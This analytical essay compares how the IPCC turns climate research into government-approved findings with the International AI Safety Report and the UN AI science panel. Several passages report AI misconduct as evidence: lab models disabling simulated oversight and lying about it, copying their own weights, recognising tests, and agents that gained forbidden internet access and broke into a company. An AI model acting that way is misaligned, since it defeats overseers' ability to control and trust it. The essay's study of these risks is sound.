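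A general warning about the future does a company little harm, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Admitting to a particular failure is more damaging. OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing details of the break-ins of 2026, and both later replaced a first explanation that had made them look better. However, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

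A better test, suggested by Exxon's history, is to compare what people inside a company believe with what the company tells the public. Exxon's scientists were more worried than its advertisements suggested. If the warnings about AI were mainly marketing, insiders should be calmer than their employers' public statements. Axios reports the reverse in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026). Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company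 may slow down or hold back.

A news story about "many" employees can't show how common the fear is, and employees may believe their own company's publicity. But a company earns nothing from customers on a model it is afraid to release, so the story fits real concern much better than a sales campaign. Real concern can still be mistaken, but it makes the companies' conduct harder to excuse, because people who think they may be building something catastrophic can't claim ignorance, as an oil executive could have in 1950.

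AI companies may resemble the oil companies more closely in their response to AI's ordinary harms. The states accuse OpenAI of telling families that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A company can be frank about the risk of extinction and still mislead customers about the product they use every day. Lawyers in such cases can demand internal documents, as they did from the tobacco companies, and these would show what OpenAI's managers knew about the harm to users when they called the product safe.

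## How does the IPCC turn research into agreed findings?

Since 1988, the IPCC, a panel of governments, has asked scientists to review the published research on climate. This gives governments a source other than oil companies, which would tell them what suited the companies. The scientists write long reports, and officials then go through a short summary with them line by line until every government present accepts it. The method is slow and gives governments a chance to weaken the text, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily dispute it later.

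### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985 scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, warned that the world might soon warm more than ever before in human history, and advised governments to start considering a treaty. According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins, some American agencies favoured a treaty while others thought the science too weak. Many officials also distrusted the small group of scientists then advising the UN, because no government had appointed them. An intergovernmental panel was acceptable to both sides because supporters of a treaty could expect stronger evidence from it and opponents could expect a say in its conclusions.

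The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, former vice-chair Jean-Pascal van Ypersele attributes the panel's creation to an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher.

The panel now has 195 member governments, which usually meet twice a year and decide by consensus. For each assessment cycle they elect a bureau of 34 climate experts to run the work. The British energy researcher Jim Skea has chaired the panel since July 2023. One working group covers the physical science, a second the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and a third ways to cut emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) explains that the panel does no research of its own and that the hundreds of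 scientists who write its reports are volunteers. In each cycle, every working group produces a report, and the panel also publishes a synthesis of all three.

### One report from outline to approval

The 2021 physical science report took almost six years, counting from the start of the cycle in October 2015. Experts drafted an outline in May 2017, and governments approved it that September. Governments and other organisations then nominated authors. A working group's bureau selects the authors, and Hicks and Ward note that it may also pick experts who were not nominated but are known for their publications. The final team of 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications.

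They wrote three drafts. Outside experts sent 23,462 comments on the first, experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the third. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. According to the IPCC (2024), authors have to address every comment, and they reply in writing to those on the main drafts. Separate review editors check that they do.

In July and August 2021, authors and government delegates spent two weeks approving the summary, meeting online because of the pandemic. Any government can object to any sentence at such a session. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that the authors decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct, and Live Science adds that they can veto text they consider inaccurate. A sentence is therefore approved only if the authors think it is true and no government maintains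 an objection. Governments approve only the summary this way, and accept the main report, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, as a whole.

### What "very likely" means

Authors of the first two assessments described uncertainty in whatever words they liked. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider, the same Schneider who had once calculated a possible ice age, wrote guidance that gave the words fixed meanings. Under the current version, authors can express uncertainty in two ways. They can state their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. If the evidence allows a probability, they can also use a scale of likelihood:

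| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 report called a climate sensitivity between 2.5 and 4 °C "likely", which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range. These probabilities are partly judgements. When assessing the cause of warming, authors have often stated a lower probability than their statistical tests gave, to allow for errors the tests might miss.

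Readers often misunderstand the terms. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90 per cent, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

| Report | Finding about human influence | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
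| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could be natural | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases probably caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Over 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since about 1950 | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was the main cause of that warming | Over 95% |
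| 2021 | Human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the air, sea and land | Stated as fact |

In 1990 the panel expected that detecting the greenhouse effect unequivocally would take a decade or more. Governments agreed the 1995 sentence on human influence in Madrid after a long argument. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted stronger wording, and delegates considered many adjectives before the panel's chair, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". Ben Santer, who later led the study of the cooling stratosphere, then revised the underlying chapter. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had helped a tobacco company distribute research money, accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Santer had made the changes in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the panel's rules required, and its leaders defended him.

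The claim changed along with the probability, so the progression was less smooth than it looks. The 2013 report said that people had caused most of the warming, whereas the "unequivocal" sentence of 2021 says only that people have warmed the planet, which is easier to be sure of. The 2021 summary makes the stronger claim separately, as an estimate that people had caused about 1.07 °C of warming by the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The measured warming was 1.06 °C.

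### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In its 2007 report, the IPCC's second working group gave a false date, 2035, for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers. It took the date from the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors kept the date. It did not appear in the summary for policymakers, and the panel withdrew it more than two years later.

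The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but that authors and review editors had given too little weight to the reviewers' doubts about the glaciers. It also criticised the second working group for giving "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence or were too vague to be proved wrong. The committee called for stronger review editors, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting mistakes. The panel adopted most of these changes over the next two years.

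### Do the reports understate the danger?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists prize restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, they wrote, and so demand more evidence for dramatic findings than for others. One of their examples was the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the IPCC did not think the process was understood well enough to give a number. The report stated the omission, but many readers remembered only the 59 centimetres.

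The glacier error went the other way, and the old temperature projections erred in both directions, so Brysse's argument is weak as a claim about climate science in general. It is much stronger for processes that scientists can't yet model, because many readers treat a danger left out of a range as if it were zero. The 2021 report handled this better by giving a likely range for sea level and adding that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

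At the IPCC's meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the proceedings of a scientific workshop on tipping points from a progress report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, refused, saying that deletion would reduce transparency.

### Government pressure on the summaries

Governments argue over the summary because its sentences end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations, as *The Politics of Approval* points out. Quartz reported that at the session that approved the 2023 synthesis report, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to hold warming to 1.5 °C, although it accepted the same figures in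 a chart.

The clearest case of deletion came in Berlin in 2014, when delegates removed charts of emissions by country income group from the third working group's summary. Several governments feared that negotiators would use the groupings to decide which countries had to cut emissions most. The material stayed in the full report. The usual defence of the process, and a fair one, is that governments can keep an awkward finding out of the summary but can't make authors withdraw it from the chapters or add something false. However, a minister who reads only the summary may still miss the finding.

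The pressure matters most for findings about cutting emissions, where almost any way of presenting the numbers implies that somebody should pay, and least for basic physics, where the authors can point to measurements.

### Reports every six or seven years

The sixth assessment took seven and a half years. Its physical science report could not use papers accepted after January 2021, and the next one will not appear before 2028. The panel also publishes special reports on faster-moving questions. Governments asked for one on 1.5 °C of warming in December 2015 and approved it in October 2018. Forster and colleagues update the main climate indicators every year, using methods close to the panel's. Their figures are more recent, but no government has approved them.

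### What the panel has achieved

Hardly any government disputes the core science in climate negotiations, and this is the panel's greatest success. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes the assessments as a shared set of facts on which governments can base negotiations and national commitments. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated the panel's reports as the best available science.

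The assessments have also influenced climate treaties. Climate Analytics (2025) credits the 1990 report with helping to start the process that led to the UN climate convention of 1992, and the fifth assessment with contributing greatly to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Negotiators did take up the reports' findings, but voters and campaigners wanted treaties too, so it is hard to say how much the reports mattered.

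Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, the year of the first assessment, to about 38 billion in 2025. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports the UN's latest estimate that the world will warm by 2.6 °C this century if countries keep their current pledges. That is 0.3 °C more than the estimate a year earlier, mainly because the United States abandoned its pledge. But it is less than the 3 to 3.5 °C that the 2015 pledges implied, so the treaties have probably had some effect.

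The panel's rules require it to be neutral on policy, so blaming it for this would be unfair. But its record is evidence that governments may not act even when they agree on the facts. They knew by 1995 that people were probably changing the climate, and by 2007 they had accepted that the probability was above 90 per cent. After that, they disagreed mainly about who should pay and how soon.

### The fight over the seventh assessment

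Governments have turned part of that conflict into a dispute about dates. Soon after the seventh assessment began in July 2023, they agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029, but they have not agreed when the three working groups should report. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, this decision took less than two years in every earlier cycle. This time, governments have failed to reach it at six meetings in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

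The dispute is over whether all three reports should be ready in time for the next global stocktake, a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. This one ends in November 2028. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the reports ready for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

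*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that delegates considered in Addis Ababa. All of them have the physical science report ready by May 2028, but they differ over the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. The emissions report would appear in September 2028 on the earliest schedule and in July 2029 on the latest. Delegates have fought for three years over this ten-month difference, which matters because a report that misses this stocktake can't inform another until 2033.

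Supporters of the slower timetable have reasonable arguments. Authors started work only after their selection in August 2025, and reviewing several long drafts at once is hard for a government with few climate specialists. Kenya's representative to the panel says that scientists in developing countries need more time to publish research for the authors to assess. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have some of the smallest staffs, mostly favour the faster schedule. Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that some concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

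The quarrel nearly stopped the work, because governments also left Addis Ababa without a budget for 2027. They agreed on one at an online meeting that ended early on 4 December 2026, but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea called the agreement encouraging, though he had warned that governments needed to settle the timetable by the end of 2026 for all the reports to be ready for the stocktake. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's press release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

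The consensus rule makes such a deadlock possible. An approved sentence has authority because no government has objected to it, but the same rule lets a few governments hold up everything else. The authors can veto false statements, but they cannot stop governments from delaying approval.

### The American withdrawal

The panel is also losing the support of the country that has given it the most money. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) contains President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 for the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The country's second departure from the Paris Agreement took effect later that month. It gave notice on 27 February that it would leave the convention, and the official notification, the United Nations' *United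 States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date of its exit. No other country has announced that it will leave the convention. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new vote in the Senate.

The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, because every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is entitled to take part, but the American government has stopped participating. In 2025 it contributed no money and, early in the year, missed a session for the first time since 1988. Over the panel's history it had given about $67 million, roughly 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions. Other countries made up for a similar cut in 2017, but the shortage is worse now. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March 2026 that the panel's fund would run out by 2028 at current rates of income and spending.

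American scientists still take part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions in the seventh assessment, although the US government nominated none of them. Universities and charities are raising money for their travel.

After the UN climate summit in Turkey in November, which the United States did not attend, Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) found that this had not happened and that he was probably distorting an update to the scenarios researchers use for future emissions. Trump rejected the science even though American officials had approved the "unequivocal" summary in 2021 along with everyone else. But if the United States stays away, its officials will have no say in the wording of the next summary.

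## Do the AI assessments do for AI what the IPCC does for climate?

Two international bodies review AI research for governments, but neither works quite like the IPCC. Both publish every year and don't need governments to approve their text. This makes their reports more up to date, but a government can dismiss a finding it dislikes without contradicting anything it approved. Both bodies also work mainly from published research, while the companies that build the most advanced AI keep much of the evidence private.

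### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Mustafa Suleyman was running an AI company, and his co-author, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. They thought lawmakers were about to regulate AI without understanding it. The panel would tell governments which AI models existed, what the models could do and how they might develop over the next three years. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped companies would report to it even before any law required it.

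Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to run their proposed AI panel, without diplomats or political appointees. The IPCC, by contrast, belongs to governments, which distinguishes it from other scientific reviews. Their panel would have been more like the small group of scientists who advised the UN on climate before 1988, whom many officials distrusted.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, argues for dividing the work. A review that involves every country will be slow. If it covers only the risks of advanced AI, it will frustrate governments that care more about getting a share of the benefits, but if it covers everything, governments will have more to argue about. If it accepts only peer-reviewed research, it will miss the latest results, many of which companies hold.

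Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments followed half of this advice. The annual report on advanced AI continued, but the UN also set up an independent panel that reports every year. Their Carnegie paper had advised against a scientist-led review inside the UN because it might weaken the coverage of AI risks without gaining the political weight that comes from involving every government.

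### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. It said the report's guiding principles drew on good practice at bodies such as the IPCC. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, one on AI capabilities and one on safeguards. The field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to the press release for the second update (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The next full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

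More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, to civil society organisations, and to companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also went to an advisory panel with members from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. IPCC authors must address every comment, whereas Bengio's team used the feedback "where appropriate".

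The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gave Bengio, as chair, final decision-making authority, and he still has ultimate responsibility for the report's text. Yet according to its disclaimer, the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent his views, those of any other contributor or those of any government. The disclaimer protects everyone's independence, but it also means that no government has committed itself to anything in the report.

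The report is hard to dismiss as the work of alarmists because of who contributed to it. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, thinks that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Arvind Narayanan, who made that argument with him, was a senior adviser, as was Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the best-known survey of AI researchers because he objected to its questions. They may not agree with every page, but people with their views had a chance to object.

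The United States did not endorse the 2026 edition, although the first edition had named its Department of Commerce as a supporter. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final one. The department has not explained why. The refusal did not delay publication, because the report needed no government's approval, but it matters for what happens next because the American government has more power than any other over the leading AI companies.

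The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The second leaves these out and concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call emerging risks, which arise from the most advanced capabilities. They narrowed the scope partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work, and partly because a careful review is most useful where the uncertainty is greatest. Someone who reads only this report will therefore learn much more about dangers that may never happen than about some that already have. Ireland's representative had complained that the general tone of the 2024 interim version was "excessively negative". The writers published his dissent, whereas at the IPCC such an objection could have delayed the summary.

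### How the 2026 edition treats loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems to have the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an opportunity to do so, all at the same time. The 2026 edition concludes that current systems show early signs of these abilities, but not at a dangerous level.

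Most of the evidence came from laboratories. Some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. One model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Another, playing a game, explained its silence by falsely saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But models could not reliably complete some of the steps they would need to keep running on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. When they misbehaved, they usually failed in simple ways or someone noticed.

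The report describes disagreements among experts without settling them. According to the report, some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so great. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them, which helps readers see what evidence would bear on each part. But it does not give the number of experts who hold each view, so "some" could mean a third of the field or a handful of people.

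IPCC authors have to attach a level of confidence to important findings. The AI assessors would be wrong to do the same for the probability of extinction, because there is no theory or past record from which to estimate it. But they could have stated their confidence in narrower claims, such as that models often recognise tests, or that no current system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down. They don't need governments to do this, since the IPCC's scales came from two scientists rather than its member states.

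The two AI bodies also define loss of control differently. The UN panel's definition is broader because it does not require that control be hard to regain, so the Hugging Face incident partly fits it but does not fit the Safety Report's definition. A minister who reads both could reasonably conclude either that loss of control has begun or that it is still hypothetical. The IPCC's three working groups share a glossary, and this would be one of the easiest practices for the AI bodies to adopt.

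### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its remit excludes military AI, a large omission for a body concerned with dangerous uses of the technology.

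More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI science panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. Such lists usually pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member with links to a state-owned bank.

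The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to economics, human rights and the safety of children. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Governments discussed the report the following week in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting created by the same resolution. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

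In between, the panel can publish short papers called thematic briefs. The first, on the break-in at Hugging Face, appeared on 21 September, about two months after the two companies disclosed the incident. The IPCC took almost three years to produce its special report on 1.5 °C of warming. A second brief, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, followed in November. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the brief's findings that a country does not have to build its own leading models and that systems which work well in English may serve speakers of other languages badly. China had urged the panel in February to prioritise this subject. The choice of topic suggests that the panel can respond to what governments care about without letting them edit the text.

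### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Governments disagreed about how much independence from them the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should have. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory role and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel, and largely prevailed. The panel says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

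The panel's independence is limited, however. Governments appoint its members, and when the General Assembly reviews its digital policy in the session that begins in September 2027, it may decide whether the panel continues. The panel could lose its mandate if it offended too many governments. Its members will know this, though the threat gives governments less control than a veto over sentences would.

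Nearly all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Council on Foreign Relations expert Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American one. Excluding all such people would deprive the panel of some of those who know the systems best. Members have to disclose their conflicts of interest, but *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that the public should be able to see each member's declaration, as it can in the European Medicines Agency's searchable database. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential and has a standing committee check them. It is reasonable to ask more of the AI panel because industry pays for so much AI research. The resolution also invites companies to contribute money, provided the contributions are public.

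Independence from the UN was also awkward because UN agencies compete for responsibility for AI and the funding that comes with it. Governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office alone, so they asked for support from several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies, but it does not direct the scientific work.

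The resolution also left out rules on how members should write reports and settle disagreements. The IPCC's member governments set such rules together. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on these procedures and publish them. Published procedures would help outsiders judge a finding, since a unanimous conclusion and one that 21 members accepted over the objections of 19 deserve different amounts of trust.

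Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The overlap has advantages, and Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts so that the two reports would complement each other. But if both bodies reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both draw on the same research and one man has great influence over both. He is also one of the most prominent people warning about AI. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists, among possible remedies, AI systems that predict without acting as agents, which is the approach of his nonprofit, LawZero. This is only one of many items listed, and other researchers reviewed the text, but the two bodies' agreement would be more convincing if one of them had a different chair.

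### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Its 195 member governments | The UK government, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary; authors can veto errors | The chair | The panel |
| Cycle | Six to seven years, plus special reports | One year, plus short updates | One year, plus thematic briefs |
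| Size | 234 authors for the 2021 physical science report alone | Over 30 writers; over 100 experts in all | 40 members |
| Uncertainty language | Fixed scales of confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words, with some forecasts and scenarios | No scale laid down in its mandate |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
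| Political standing | Governments have accepted the findings; the US no longer takes part | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have advisers; the US declined to back the 2026 edition | 117 countries voted for its members; the US voted against |

The last row partly reflects American politics in 2026, so it is weaker evidence about the design of the three bodies than it seems. The United States rejected all three within about five weeks, although only one of them requires government approval.

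### What the AI bodies gain and lose without government approval

The UN panel can publish faster because it does not need the consent of every government. If it did, the United States could have blocked the preliminary report, and the brief on Hugging Face might still be in draft. The disputes that have held up the IPCC's timetable for three years could not arise in the same form on the panel.

The AI panel also avoids pressure from governments to weaken its wording, a danger that would be worse for AI than it is for climate. IPCC authors resist such pressure best where they can point to measurements, and AI assessors have fewer of these. If delegates from the countries with the largest AI industries disputed a sentence about misalignment, the assessors would often have only their judgement to support it and would probably have to accept something vaguer.

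The main thing AI assessments lack is government commitment. No government has bound itself to their findings as governments do when they approve an IPCC summary. Approval did not stop Donald Trump from rejecting climate science, but it has kept almost every other country working from the same facts for decades. It also teaches officials what the summary says, because delegates spend two weeks arguing over it. A minister who is simply sent a report may not know what it says.

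An assessment still involves political choices when governments are left out. Salvaggio regards even the panel's attempt at a neutral definition of AI as political, and scientists make choices of this kind whether or not diplomats take part.

Independence from government approval seems right for now. Little knowledge about advanced AI is settled enough for governments to approve, and it changes too quickly for a long negotiation. The case for approval will become stronger as some findings prove durable. Governments could then approve a short list of them every few years, without delaying the annual reports. Under Resolution 79/325, governments will already hold talks around the second Global Dialogue to agree on "common understandings", but these will cover priorities for governing AI, not the science. The talks may also be difficult, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening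 US-China divide* describes China building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The evidence dilemma and the speed of the hazard

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma as a choice between two mistakes. If governments act too early, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for firm evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The UN panel puts more emphasis on the second mistake.

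Climate scientists faced the same dilemma in 1979, but the climate changed slowly enough for research to catch up. At the present rate of 0.27 °C per decade, the world warms by about 0.2 °C in the seven and a half years that the IPCC's sixth assessment took. The underlying physics does not change, so a measurement of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation is as useful now as when it was made. Evidence about AI goes out of date because researchers may need months to learn how a model behaves, and by then the company may have released a successor.

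METR's figures give a rough idea of how much faster AI is changing than the climate. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is roughly a threefold increase in a year. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the increase is tenfold. AI therefore changes much more between editions of the annual AI report than the climate does between IPCC assessments. These figures come from tests, and progress on messier real work has been slower, but even a doubling every year would be very fast compared with changes in the climate.

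The evidence dilemma is most serious for steps that cannot be reversed, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or building a system that might be able to defeat its overseers. For ordinary failures, governments can often wait and see, even when AI is advancing quickly, because a company can withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon. Delay is more dangerous with climate change, because each year's carbon dioxide emissions add to a problem that nobody can quickly undo.

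Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger what action can reduce the dilemma. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, recommends such "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise to add specified safeguards before releasing a model if the model passes a certain test of its ability to help make weapons. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the method depends on reliable test results, and a model that detects it is being tested may perform below its actual ability.

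### How quickly the 2026 edition went out of date

Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. The table sets some of their statements beside later figures.

| | 2026 edition | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | Just over 2 hours | 17.4 hours in April; about a working week in November |
| Task length at 80% success | 25 minutes | 3.1 hours in April |
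| Time for task length to double | About 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Mathematics | Could not solve problems that need new insight | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| Undermining of oversight | Mostly in laboratories, and usually clumsy or detected | Agents at OpenAI broke into a real company and went unchecked for weeks |

These figures should be compared only at the same success rate. The summary of the 2026 edition says that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, which corresponds to the 80 per cent figure. The forty-hour working week reported in November uses METR's headline measure, 50 per cent success. At that rate, task length rose from just over two hours to forty in a year, which is less than a twentyfold increase. Comparing the forty hours with the half hour would wrongly suggest an eightyfold increase. Even the comparison at 50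 per cent is loose, because METR had added longer tasks by November.

The April figures allow a fairer comparison, because they give the horizon of a single model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at both success rates. Its horizon was about eight times the earlier figure at 50 per cent and about seven times at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is very uncertain, but at a doubling every seven months, the horizon would only have about doubled by April. In November METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

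The 2026 edition forecast that, at the current rate, AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. By April, this had not yet come true at the success rate that best fits the forecast, although progress had been faster than forecast. The summary gives no success rate, but "several days" fits 80 per cent. Starting from 25 minutes, the starting figure at 80 per cent, and doubling every seven months gives about 53 hours by January 2030, or between six and seven working days. Starting from two hours gives more than six working weeks. The April figure at 80 per cent was only 3.1 hours.

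The general statements held up better than the numbers. Bengio's team warned that models were learning to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in their evaluations, which was making testing before release less reliable. The incidents of the following summer confirmed this. Their judgement that current systems could not cause a permanent loss of control still stands, since people regained control in every incident. A minister who read the report in December 2026 would have underestimated what AI could do but understood the main problems.

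More frequent reports would help keep the numbers current. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, recommended that each of the UN panel's working groups publish a report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. This schedule would suit well-staffed governments better than small ones, which already struggle to review the IPCC's drafts.

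More frequent reports would not have solved the most important problem of 2026. When the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a team at OpenAI had known for about a month that agents had gained forbidden internet access, but the public did not know, so even a panel that reported every week would have missed it. The IPCC can rely on published research because anyone can measure the air, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know particularly little about the systems AI companies use internally, and these include the companies' most powerful models.

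### Other ways to assess AI

Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would collect data from AI companies, remove commercial secrets and pass the rest to researchers. They thought the government institutes that test AI models could do this. Intermediaries would probably improve the reports more than any other change to the present system, because better procedures can't make up for missing evidence. They would work only if companies had to supply the data or at least explain a refusal.

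Possible permanent hosts for the annual report on advanced AI include a network of government AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. The network would have technical experts and close contact with companies, but most countries have no such institute. The OECD has long produced annual expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is less tied to governments but has less secure funding. The report still depends on the British government, and its secretariat is largely based in the UK AI Security Institute. The arrangement has worked well so far, but a future British government could end it.

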